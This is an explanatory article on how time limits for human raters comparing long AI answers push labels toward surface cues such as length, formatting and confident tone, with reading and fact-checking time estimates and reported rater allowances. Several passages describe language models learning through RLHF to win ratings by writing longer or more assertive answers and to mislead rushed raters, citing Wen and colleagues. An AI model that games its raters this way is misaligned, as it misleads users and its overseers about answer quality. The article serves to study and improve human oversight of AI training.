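# Time limits and surface judgements when human raters compare long AI answers

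## How raters compare AI answers and where time limits enter

Pairwise comparison is a common way to collect human judgements of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. Developers use these records to rank models and to train new ones. Some tasks don't need human raters, because a program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, but no such program exists for much of what people ask of a chatbot. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a collection of some 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity and pace are hard to verify.

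More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on that one collection. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts and rate ChatGPT's answers. A *rater* is a person paid to judge AI answers; papers also use the terms annotator, crowdworker or evaluator. An *item* is one unit of the work, usually a prompt with two answers. An item's *time allowance* is the number of minutes a rater may spend on it, or that the employer expects them to spend.

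### One item from start to finish

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how raters make a single comparison. The 16 raters, all with at least a master's degree, compared long research reports written by AI systems. They saw the query at the top of the page and two reports side by side, in random order and under neutral names that hid which system wrote which. They noted what the query asked for, then read one report in full and then the other before comparing them. Next, they went through both again and assessed how well each answered the question and how useful, complete and coherent it was. They then chose between the reports and typed a reason of one to three sentences. Lv and colleagues required this sequence because raters commonly commit to a preference after skimming the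 first few paragraphs.

Other projects arrange the work differently. The OpenAI contractors Cox describes read the prompt, write a summary of what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. Wang and colleagues encourage raters to search the internet, for instance to check facts, but forbid them to use language models. Their average item has about 2,600 characters of conversation before the answers and about 1,700 characters in each answer, so a rater has roughly a thousand words of English to read before looking anything up.

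The rater's recorded choice is called a *preference label*, and its form varies. Wang and colleagues use a six-step scale, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with an extra option for when both answers are invalid. Raters must also give a reason of 10 to 50 words. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters used a five-step scale with "about the same" in the middle, and the reason was optional. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares preference choices with scoring against a written list of criteria, had no tie option, so raters had to choose the answer they slightly preferred, even if the choice felt like a coin toss.

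Raters also don't always give the same label when they judge a pair again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less consistent, and the researchers used only the "much better" labels to test models. The sample is small, but it suggests that short time limits are not the only cause of inconsistent labels.

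### From preference labels to a trained model

Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers train a stand-in. A *reward model* is a model that learns from preference labels to predict which answers people will prefer. In its usual form it gives every answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices according to a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

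P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap moves the probability closer to zero or one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, but they depend just as much on what raters chose.

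Suppose that raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The formula fits those choices only if the longer answer scores about 0.4 higher. The language model can then raise its score on any prompt by writing more, and training pushes it to do so. Random slips, such as clicking the wrong button, have a milder effect. They move raters' choices towards 50:50 and shrink all the score gaps, but they don't favour any feature of the answers. Lv and colleagues collected at least three judgements per pair and took the majority, which cancels mistakes that raters make independently but not a leaning that most of them share.

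Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities. The first is actual correctness, which takes untimed experts to establish and is therefore too expensive to measure at scale. The second is the rating a person gives under a time limit. The third is the automatic score that stands in for that person during training. This score will tend to leave out whatever raters miss.

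### Four kinds of time limit

Time limits come in four forms, which differ in what an extra minute costs the rater.

With a hard timeout, software closes the item when time runs out. On Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants, the researcher states an intended completion time and the platform derives a maximum from it. A participant who overruns the maximum cannot submit, and according to Prolific's *Why does my submission show as timed-out?*, researchers typically do not pay for such work. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, has a similar rule. The customer sets a payment and a duration in seconds for each task, and once the duration has passed, Amazon treats the task as abandoned and can offer it to someone else. Wen and colleagues gave their raters 3 minutes for a question about a long passage and 10 minutes for a computer program. A generous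 timeout has little effect on the judgement, since most raters finish well before it. A tight one makes checking risky, because a rater who runs over may lose the pay for the minutes already spent. Commercial raters face this too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) with the organisation TechEquity and the union Communications Workers of America (CWA), quotes a former worker on the platform Outlier who described tasks that expired after an hour and paid nothing.

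A monitored target average gives raters more leeway on any one item. The employer sets an expected handling time and watches how each rater's average compares with it. In the CWA survey of 160 workers, 69% had jobs with "average estimated times", and one contractor on Google projects described checking facts all day at five minutes a task under close monitoring. A rater with a five-minute target can spend 12 minutes on a hard item, but must then finish the next two in 90 seconds each to stay on target. Those two items may be rushed even if they weren't difficult, and the average in the employer's records still looks fine. Some employers also penalize raters for running over. A worker for the contractor Telus said that ten minutes on a five-minute task earned five minutes' pay.

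Some studies set a time target without penalizing raters who miss it, and others discourage raters from working too fast. *JudgmentBench* asked raters to spend under 20 minutes on each evaluation, even if a precise answer seemed to need more, and allowed them to skim the documents. Lv and colleagues encouraged raters to spend 10 to 15 minutes on average, and had any pair finished in under 3 minutes judged again.

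Fixed payment per item sets no deadline, but raters earn less per hour the longer they take. In an example from Prolific's *Estimated vs average reward per hour*, a researcher offers £3 for a study that should take 20 minutes, or £9 an hour. A participant who finishes in 10 minutes earns £18 an hour, while one who takes 40 earns £4.50, which is less than Prolific's £6 minimum for the advertised rate. Lv and colleagues also paid per pair. Their 3-minute minimum only partly offsets the incentive to rush, because a rater who takes 4 minutes meets it and still earns about three times the intended hourly rate. Wen and colleagues instead paid $3 for a correct judgement of a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. They could do that because they already knew the right answers, which an employer collecting new labels usually does not.

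Visitors to the public website ChatbotArena are unpaid and have no time limit. They enter their own prompts, look at the outputs of two models and indicate which is better. Nobody gives them a reason to check the answers, and they lose nothing by voting after five seconds. The lack of a time limit is therefore poor evidence of care, though untimed raters can be careful when asked to be. For example, one set of judgements that Wen and colleagues reused came from evaluators who were told to do their best without time constraints.

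Researchers sometimes rush raters on purpose. In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025), two raters worked through 250 pairs and were paid per pair. The researchers set a time constraint to imitate users who judge quickly. This is a sensible way to measure first impressions, but the labels would be weak evidence that the preferred answers were correct.

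### Checking an answer and judging its surface

A rater can choose between answers by comparing their *checkable claims* (single statements that someone can verify as true or false) with a source, a calculation or her own knowledge. She can also go by *surface cues*, which are features visible without any checking, such as length, formatting or *assertiveness* (how confidently an answer is worded, whether or not it is right). Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argue in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters look for shortcuts, so they tend to judge by properties like fluency before properties like factual accuracy that take effort to establish.

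The data from Hosking and colleagues fit that account. When several crowdworkers marked the same answers for specific faults, they agreed closely on whether an answer had refused the request (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). A refusal is obvious at a glance, but finding a factual error may take a search. When other crowdworkers gave the same answers an overall score, refusals affected the scores most and factual errors much less. Hosking and colleagues did not compare different time allowances, so these figures show which faults raters tend to overlook but not how much haste contributes. They also found that assertive wording makes raters less likely to notice factual errors.

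Judging by surface features can be reasonable, since a longer answer may well be more complete and headings can make a complicated one easier to follow. Lv and colleagues let formatting count where it improves coherence, but warn raters against rewarding formatting, length or the number of citations for its own sake. Raters in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) saw answers as raw text with the formatting symbols showing, and were told not to let the symbols influence them. A rater can accept such an instruction and still not have time to check the answers instead of relying on surface features.

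A label alone cannot show which route a rater took, as an invented pair illustrates. Two answers respond to the prompt "When did the Suez Canal open, and how long did it take to build?" Answer A gives an opening date of 1869 after ten years of work, in a confident tone, with a heading, the date in bold and two paragraphs of history. Answer B is one line, "Probably 1867, after about eight years." Rater 1 looks up the date and chooses A. Rater 2 looks up nothing, likes the bold date and confident tone, and also chooses A. Both raters record "A is better", and both could honestly write that A seemed more accurate and more detailed. This is an *aligned pair*, in which the better-looking answer is also the more correct one.

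If we swap the facts but keep the style, A gives 1867 and eight years while B gives 1869 and ten. This is a *conflicting pair*, in which the better-looking answer is the less correct one. Rater 1 switches to B. Rater 2 stays with A, and the label that goes into the training data now favors an answer with a wrong date in bold type. Even here, one label proves little about the rater, because someone who checked nothing may happen to remember 1869, and someone who checked may decide that two paragraphs of good history outweigh a wrong year.

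### The false positive rate

Some studies ask raters to judge one answer at a time as right or wrong, which makes missed errors simpler to measure. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. Suppose a rater judges 10 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and accepts 9 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Her false positive rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

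Two other figures from the same count are easy to confuse with it. Her overall error rate is 25%, because she made 5 mistakes in 20 judgements (she accepted 4 wrong answers and rejected 1 correct one). Of the 13 answers she accepted, 4 were wrong, which is 31%. Both figures depend on how many answers in the batch were wrong.

Suppose she then works through the same kind of batch in a hurry and accepts 9 correct answers and 7 wrong ones. Her false positive rate is now 70%. She approves 80% of the answers, up from 65%, and a developer who tracks only approval would see an improvement, although the answers are no better. Wen and colleagues faced a related problem when they compared a model before and after RLHF, since the two versions may fail on different questions. They therefore computed the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong.

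A rater comparing two answers doesn't accept or reject either one, so the nearest equivalent is the share of conflicting pairs in which she prefers the less correct answer. A rater who does so in 9 of 20 conflicting pairs scores 45%. The count must exclude aligned pairs, because even a rater who only skims gets those right.

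## How much time a careful comparison needs and how much raters get

To choose correctly in a conflicting pair, a rater usually has to check something, and checking takes much longer than reading. The minutes that one item needs are roughly:

time = words ÷ reading speed + claims checked × minutes per claim + fixed time

"Words" means both answers together, and the fixed time covers reading the prompt and writing the reason. Someone who already has a time limit can turn the formula round to see how much checking it allows:

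claims checked = (time allowance − reading time − fixed time) ÷ minutes per claim

Researchers have measured reading speed well, but estimates of the time it takes to check one claim range from ten seconds to more than twelve minutes, depending largely on whether the checker already has the right source open.

### Reading time and fixed time

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, and fiction at 260 because its words are shorter. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute. Reading two 500-word answers once takes 4.2 minutes at the average speed, 5.7 minutes at the slow end and 3.3 at the fast end. Raters who read each answer twice, as Lv and colleagues' raters did with each report, would need up to twice as long.

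The fixed time depends on the design of the item. Two minutes is reasonable for reading a short prompt and writing a one-line reason, but reading a long conversation can take that long by itself. The conversation before the answers takes about 1.8 minutes to read in the average item from Wang and colleagues.

Simplifying the feedback form may save raters little time. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed annotators who compared pairs of long answers to deliberately challenging questions about a document. Annotators took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, when they only chose between the two answers. When they also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each, they took 455 seconds, although they marked about five passages per answer. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest the difference is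 small probably because even a plain choice requires careful reading and some unspoken reasoning about what is good or bad.

### How many claims there are to check

The count depends on how finely one divides the text. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) broke AI-written biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information. A sentence listing three television programmes in which a singer had appeared became eight facts, including that one of the programmes is a television programme. Biographies of 111 to 155 words contained 26 to 41 facts, or 22 to 27 per hundred words. Two 500-word answers written as densely would together contain more than 200.

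No employer expects a rater to look up 200 facts, so counting sentences is more practical. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a collection of ChatGPT answers checked by hand, 278 of 311 sentences contained something worth checking. The rest were opinions, questions and the like. At about 20 words a sentence, a thousand words contain 50 sentences, and about 45 of them would need a check. Assuming 40 claims for two 500-word answers therefore means roughly one check per factual sentence. That is a low estimate, because one sentence can be partly right. ChatGPT's sentences in the biographies held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not.

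Some claims also matter more than others. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators label 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Of these claims, 25% directly answered the question, 65% added related information, and 9% were unrelated. For example, if the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, a claim that it is free answers directly, while a claim that the hospital may charge for treatment adds related information. If the same shares held for the pair of 500-word answers, about 10 of the 40 claims would directly answer the question.

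Two answers to the same prompt often share claims, so a rater may have fewer to check than the length of the pair suggests. If each answer makes 20 claims and 10 of them appear in both, the rater has 30 to look up instead of 40. Min and colleagues gave each annotator three biographies of the same person together because this saved time overall.

### How long one check takes

The fastest rate comes from *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), whose human annotators got through about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. They could work this fast because the answers averaged 97 characters, a program had already cut them into fragments of around 20 characters, and each question came with a Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Once annotators have found the relevant passage, they may be able to judge several fragments at once.

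Min and colleagues paid freelance fact-checkers $15 to $25 an hour and spent $4 on each biography, which implies 10 to 16 minutes per biography and about 15 to 35 seconds per fact. These annotators also knew where to look, since they checked everything against Wikipedia. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), experienced fact-checkers took only 3 to 5 minutes per generated paragraph. When two of them labelled the same paragraph, they agreed on 74% to 85% of the facts, compared with 88% to 96% for the biographies. The faster pace may not explain the lower agreement, because the two projects used different AI systems.

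Niwa and colleagues report about 3 minutes per claim, from 294 hours of work on 5,856 judgements. Their annotators worked through up to ten web pages already collected for each claim, in a given order, and stopped once they could decide. The figure also includes reading the question and the whole answer, recording two labels and copying out the passage that decided the judgement. An ordinary rater would skip the copying but would have to find the pages. Even with the pages supplied, the annotators could neither confirm nor refute 29% of the claims. A rater searching the open web with no stopping rule could spend a long time on claims like those.

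Searching for evidence from scratch is far slower. In a preliminary trial for *Factcheck-Bench*, a fully focused annotator needed more than four hours, or 12 minutes a sentence, for a document of about 400 words and 20 sentences. The annotators had more to do than a rater would, because they split the text into claims, collected up to five pieces of evidence for each, wrote corrections and typed everything into a data file. But the search for evidence took the most time, particularly on unfamiliar topics. Automatic help with the intermediate steps cut the work to 15 to 30 minutes per answer, though these answers averaged only 73 words. Of the 3,305 pieces of evidence the automatic search returned, 2,057 were irrelevant to the claim.

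Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) say in *DeepFact* that checking a single claim in an AI-written research report can take hours, and that a report may contain hundreds of claims.

### A worked example

Comparing two 500-word answers with 40 claims between them would take 62 minutes, assuming 2 minutes of fixed time and 1.5 minutes per claim. The 1.5 minutes is a planning assumption between two figures: the half-minute or less that the biographies imply when the source is known, and the 3 minutes that Niwa and colleagues measured when there was a set of pages to look through.

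Reading 1,000 words at 238 words per minute takes 4.2 minutes. The fixed time adds 2 minutes, so the rater has used 6.2 minutes before checking anything. Forty checks take another 60 minutes, so a full comparison needs about 66 minutes.

A 30-minute limit leaves 23.8 minutes for checking, enough for about 16 claims, or 40% of them. A 15-minute limit leaves 8.8 minutes, enough for about 6 claims, or 15%. Halving the limit cuts checking time by 63% because the reading still takes just as long. At 10 minutes, the rater can check two or three claims. At 5 minutes, she can't finish reading and write a reason, let alone check any claims.

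The result depends heavily on the minutes per claim, as the table shows for the same pair of answers.

| Minutes per claim | Conditions like those in | Time to check all 40 claims, with reading and fixed time | Claims checked in 30 minutes | Claims checked in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | Dentan and colleagues: fragments, one page supplied | 13 minutes | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | Min and colleagues: biographies, Wikipedia (time inferred from cost) | 26 minutes | 40 | 18 |
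| 1.5 | Planning assumption | 66 minutes | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | Niwa and colleagues: up to ten pages supplied | 126 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 12 | *Factcheck-Bench* trial: open search, whole sentences | 8 hours | 2 | fewer than 1 |

The rows are based on different ways of counting claims, so it helps to compare totals for whole answers. The cost of checking the biographies implies that checking every atomic fact in a thousand words would take 70 to 115 minutes. The answers Niwa and colleagues used averaged 11.3 claims, so at 3 minutes per claim, checking one answer would take 34 minutes and checking two would take 68. About an hour is therefore a fair estimate for a thousand words of ordinary factual text, if good sources are easy to reach.

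The harm from partial checking depends on how many errors there are to find. In the data from Niwa and colleagues, 21% of the claims that could be judged true or false from the evidence were false. At that rate, about 8 of the 40 claims would be false, and a rater who checks 6 at random would have about a 76% chance of finding at least one error, though she would still have a poor idea of which answer contains more. If only one of the 40 claims is false, her chance of finding it falls to 15%. The answers in that study came from older models such as GPT-3.5. As models make fewer mistakes, an incomplete check becomes more likely to miss the error that makes one answer worse than the other.

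Raters don't choose claims at random. A rater who starts at the top and stops when time runs out leaves the end unchecked, and Min and colleagues found that errors were more common in the later parts of the biographies for all three systems they tested.

### Why word count is not enough

A longer answer takes longer to read and usually contains more claims. If both answers in the example grow to 1,000 words and their claims double, the full comparison takes 130 minutes instead of 66. Raising the time limit in proportion to word count would roughly match this increase if the claims stayed equally hard to check.

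Claims on harder topics take longer to check, and word counts don't measure this difference. Suppose one pair of 500-word answers is about a well-known politician and takes half a minute per claim to check, while another pair of the same length is about drug regulation and takes 3 minutes per claim. The pairs need 26 and 126 minutes. An employer who allows the average, 76 minutes, for each pair leaves 50 minutes unused on the first and time for only 23 of the 40 checks on the second. Labels from the harder pair will therefore be less reliable.

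The time a comparison takes depends on the kind of evidence. Niwa and colleagues left PDF files out of their search because documents of dozens of pages would have taken annotators too long. They also found that 46% of their questions had answers that change over time, such as whether a company offers a certain product. For these questions, a rater has to find a relevant page from the right date.

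Difficulty also depends on who does the checking. Huang and colleagues note that even a slight departure from an expert's own field can make a claim much harder to verify. Employers can limit this problem by letting raters skip items outside their knowledge, but Google's contractor GlobalLogic removed that option in 2024. According to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, raters of Google's Gemini had previously been told to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new instructions told them instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of knowledge. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, which is true, but a rater who must judge accuracy on an unfamiliar subject needs more time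 than a specialist would for an answer of the same length.

No practical time limit guarantees a correct label for the hardest material. Huang and colleagues had PhD-level specialists check reports on research questions the specialists had written, and told them that hidden test claims would affect their pay. Without assistance, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

### How long raters take when they have time to spare

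Raters often use much less time than they could. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers comparing AI-written legal documents were advised to spend up to 20 minutes on each evaluation, but they took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. An average reader covers about 460 words in that time. In half of the comparisons, one document was at least 595 words longer than the other, so the extra length alone would take two and a half minutes to read.

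The comparisons were fast partly because each lawyer compared the same three documents in three pairs, so by the last pair she had already read both. But three comparisons at the median pace take less than six minutes, which is short for reading three legal documents and leaves little time to verify anything in them. *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that the speed may partly reflect shortcuts. When the lawyers scored single documents against a written list of criteria, the median time was 4.73 minutes.

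CH-Wang and colleagues recorded seven minutes per comparison, which looks more like careful reading. Their annotators highlighted about 415 words per answer, so unless the highlights overlapped, each pair held at least 830 words and took three and a half minutes to read. That left another three and a half minutes for the question, the source document and the decision, which would be enough to check two claims at 1.5 minutes each.

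People chose how long to spend, so these times don't measure how long a comparison needs. An employer who set a three-minute limit based on a two-minute median would be giving raters only enough time to skim.

### Allowances on record

Most published figures for commercial raters concern Google's chatbots. Some of these figures come from documents that reporters saw, and the rest come from what raters told reporters.

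*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report, describes 2023 instructions for raters of Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini. Deadlines for auditing an answer were as short as three minutes. Raters were to look for misleading content using their current knowledge or a quick web search, and the guidelines included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". One example answer, to the question of who Michael Jackson was, dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, an error the guidelines described as verifiably incorrect but minor in context.

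The three-minute deadline fits the instructions, since it is enough time to read a 200-word answer, make one quick search and choose a rating. But the resulting labels are not evidence that an answer was accurate, because a rater could follow the guidelines exactly and still approve a false date. Google told Bloomberg that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other attributes, which would make a short time limit more defensible for those tasks. However, the instructions also included an example about the right dose of a blood-pressure drug, and a quick search is a weak basis for judging that.

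Raters described even shorter limits. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* summarises interviews that Insider published in 2023 with raters who chose the better of two chatbot answers. They reported having between 60 seconds and several minutes per task. Some said they guessed because they had no time to research technical topics, and one spoke of "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task". An average reader reads 238 words in 60 seconds, so a rater with that limit has to choose before reading both answers in full, unless they are very short.

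By 2025 the reported limits were longer. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian article by Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic raters. One said that her limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15 about six months after she started. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of around 500 words, sometimes more. Another had 10 minutes per task. A third was told there was no time limit, but then had to explain why she had spent an hour on one task. A fourth, asked to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, said he had no knowledge of either. All of these are workers' accounts, and GlobalLogic declined to comment.

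The cut from 30 minutes to 15 matches the worked example if each task involved two answers. If a task involved only one 500-word answer with 20 claims, a full check would take 34 minutes on the same assumptions. A rater could then check about 17 of the claims in the original 30 minutes, but only about 7 in 15 minutes.

The clearest figures for 2026 come from research projects such as *JudgmentBench* and Lv and colleagues' study, which set time targets of 10 to 20 minutes. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes his own commercial work under hard timeouts. He writes that he had to rush but does not say how many minutes he had. The 3- and 10-minute limits in Wen and colleagues' experiment are within the range that commercial raters report.

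None of these accounts or documents gives a rule for converting length or difficulty into minutes. Google's contractors evidently set different limits for different tasks, but the reports don't explain how they chose them. *JudgmentBench* gave the same advice for all 30 of its legal tasks, but the time lawyers took varied a good deal. The median for a whole task was 11.6 minutes when the document analysed a court's order on a motion to dismiss, and 21.6 minutes when it answered the arguments in a summary judgment brief.

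### Setting an allowance from an untimed pilot

An employer can measure the time that careful checking takes on its own items before setting a limit:

1. Draw a sample that covers the real range of prompts, and record the number of words and checkable claims in each item.
2. Sort the items into groups by length and difficulty. Useful signs of difficulty are whether the rater has a source to hand, whether the subject needs training, and whether a check means searching through long documents.
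3. Have several raters judge each item with no time limit and no reward for speed. Ask them to note which claims they checked and where.
4. Set each group's limit at a high percentile of its times, such as the 90th.

Step 3 needs the most care, because removing the limit doesn't make people check. If the pilot raters skim, the employer will measure how long skimming takes instead of how long a careful comparison takes. To guard against this, the employer can keep a record of the claims checked and include a few items with planted errors, then leave out the times of raters who miss most of those errors. Having several raters compare the same item also helps to distinguish difficult items from slow raters.

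Another test is whether the pilot times rise by at least 0.42 minutes for every hundred words, which is the time needed just to read them under the formula. If items with more claims take no longer than other items of the same length, the raters probably weren't checking claims.

A time limit set at a high percentile of checking times works better than one set at the average, because a few items usually take much longer to check than the rest. Suppose that ten careful judgements in one group took 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 23, 28, 37 and 56 minutes. A limit at the mean, 24 minutes, would interrupt three of the ten, while a 40-minute limit would interrupt one. The interrupted judgements tend to involve the items where the answer was hardest to establish. Raters therefore need a way to mark an item as unfinished, or they will fill in a guess that looks like any other label.

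Ten recorded times per group are too few to estimate a 90th percentile. There is a 35% chance that all ten fall below the true value, in which case even the longest would be too low a limit. With 30 times per group, that chance falls to 4%.

Logged times can include breaks. One time logged for *JudgmentBench* was 3,244 minutes, more than two days, and its timing figures exclude records of over 30 minutes. CH-Wang and colleagues dropped any time that was further from the median than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the data). Both rules are reasonable for describing typical times but risky for setting a limit. Applied to the ten judgements above, the second rule would discard everything over 38.5 minutes, including the 56-minute judgement, even if the rater had spent all of that time checking. It is safer to log inactivity directly or give raters a pause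 button, and to keep long times when the record shows work throughout.

The pilot may show that raters need more time than the employer can pay for. The employer can then reduce the work, for example by splitting an item into smaller checks or by naming the claims that matter most. In the worked example, checking only the 10 claims that bear directly on the question would take about 21 minutes instead of 66. If the employer shortened the time but kept the same instructions, each rater would have to decide which checks to drop.

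## How a shortage of time shifts judgement toward surface cues

A rater who has 15 minutes for a comparison that needs 66 still has to record a choice. She can check a handful of claims but has to judge the rest on some other basis. Psychologists studied this situation long before chatbots existed, in people filling in surveys and people reading arguments they had little reason to care about. Most of that work varied how much readers knew or cared, but some experiments on reading tests and news headlines varied how much time people had.

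### Satisficing and heuristic processing

To answer a survey question properly, a respondent has to understand it, search her memory, combine what she remembers into a judgement and find the response that matches. Survey researchers use the term *satisficing* for settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. In the weak form, she goes through all four steps less carefully and takes the first answer that seems good enough. In the strong form, she skips the memory search and the judgement and picks something that looks reasonable, such as agreement with whatever the question asserts. *Satisficing*, an early paper on the idea, notes that people's ability and motivation to answer accurately interact with the burden the survey puts on them.

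Comparing two long answers takes a lot of effort, and raters can satisfice weakly or strongly. In the weak form, a rater reads both answers, looks up one date and decides on that basis. In the strong form, she sees that one answer has headings and four extra paragraphs, chooses it and types "more thorough" as her reason.

Research on persuasion gives a better idea of which features people fall back on. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues in Persuasion* (Chaiken, 1980) distinguished two ways of judging a message. In *systematic processing*, people assess whether the arguments are sound. In *heuristic processing*, they apply a simple rule, such as that experts can usually be believed. Such a rule takes little effort and is often right, but people who rely on it sometimes accept conclusions they would have rejected if they had examined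 the arguments.

In her first experiment, undergraduates read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should switch to trimesters. The administrator gave either six arguments or two, and had earlier either praised or insulted undergraduates. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, and the rest expected to discuss a different one. Among students who expected to discuss the same topic, six arguments changed more minds than two, and the speaker's likability made no difference. The other students were persuaded more by the likable speaker, and it didn't matter how many arguments they read.

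Chaiken's second experiment set the cue against the content, as a conflicting pair does. One message had five arguments from an unlikable speaker, and the other had one argument from a likable speaker. Students with little at stake found the likable speaker's message significantly more persuasive, while those with more at stake leaned slightly towards the message with five arguments.

The number of arguments can also be a cue. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) cites a 1984 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in which readers who were apparently following simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. That seems to conflict with Chaiken's first experiment, where the less involved students ignored the number. This may be because her students had an easier cue in the speaker's manner.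 In a later chapter, Chaiken included the surface and structural features of a message among the cues that people use. A chatbot's answer has no likable speaker, so its length and tone may influence raters more.

Her first experiment also found that the students persuaded by six arguments were the ones who read carefully. A preference for the longer list therefore doesn't prove that a reader took a shortcut, because extra arguments can give a careful reader more reasons to agree.

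*A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012) holds that people are unlikely to process information systematically unless they want to think carefully and are able to, which includes having enough knowledge and time. Heuristic processing depends much less on motivation or ability. A shorter time limit therefore makes it harder for raters to check an answer, but they can still see a bold heading just as easily.

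### A simple model

A formula like the one for reward models can show what this does to preference labels:

P(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × C + b × S))

C is the difference in correctness between A and B, and S is the difference in surface appeal. For simplicity, each is +1 when A is better in that respect and −1 when B is. The weight *a* grows with the time available, because checking reveals which answer is correct, while *b* stays the same. In this example, *b* is 1, and *a* is 2 when time is ample and 0.3 when it is short. These values are made up for illustration.

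| Pair | Correct answer chosen, ample time | Correct answer chosen, short time |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned: the correct answer also looks better | 95% | 79% |
| Equally polished answers | 88% | 57% |
| Conflicting: the wrong answer looks better | 73% | 33% |

In conflicting pairs, raters choose the wrong but polished answer 27% of the time when they have ample time and 67% of the time when they are rushed. Their accuracy falls by 40 percentage points on these pairs and by 17 on aligned pairs.

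An overall accuracy figure can hide this. In a set where one pair in five is conflicting and the rest are aligned, overall accuracy falls from 91% to about 70%. An employer who sees 70% may conclude that the labels are noisy but usable, although they are wrong on two-thirds of the conflicting pairs.

When raters are short of time, collecting more labels per pair makes the problem worse. Most raters then favour the polished answer, so taking a majority vote of three who judge independently raises its wins in conflicting pairs from 67% to 74%. With ample time, the same vote cuts its wins from 27% to 18%.

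Rushed labels also make raters seem to like polish more than they do. In a batch with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting pairs, the polished answer wins 61% of comparisons with ample time and 73% with short time. The raters' liking for polish, *b*, is the same in both cases, but with less time they find fewer errors to weigh against it. A reward model trained on the short-time labels would therefore learn a stronger preference for polish.

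Large errors are easier to catch. If the correct answer is better by four units instead of one, even a rushed rater chooses it over a more polished answer 55% of the time. Rushing does the most harm when the error is small or well hidden, and these errors also take the longest to check.

The model's formula adds the two influences together, whatever mental process lies behind them. It therefore doesn't depend on the two-route account of persuasion, which Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) challenge.

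This result depends on *b* staying constant, meaning that raters under time pressure use surface cues as much as before. If hurrying makes them less sensitive to everything, both weights shrink. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.15, which keeps their original ratio, the wrong but polished answer wins only 46% of conflicting pairs. Those labels would be close to random and mostly a waste of money, but they would not teach a model to prefer polish.

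### Experiments that vary the time

Researchers in many fields have found a *speed–accuracy trade-off*, meaning that people who respond faster are usually less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. How much accuracy falls depends on how tight the time limit is. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, participants judged faces at target times of one, two or four seconds. They could keep to the two- and four-second targets but struggled with the one-second target, where they were also least accurate.

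*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) compared short and unlimited time on material closer to long AI answers. Its reading test used stories and articles of 1,500 to 6,000 words, with four options for each question, and 45 people recruited on Mechanical Turk answered the questions in two ways. In the timed version, they read the question and options for as long as they liked, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords and five more seconds to choose. An average reader covers about 160 words in 40 seconds, or a tenth of the shortest texts. In the untimed version, they read the whole text carefully and answered 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes.

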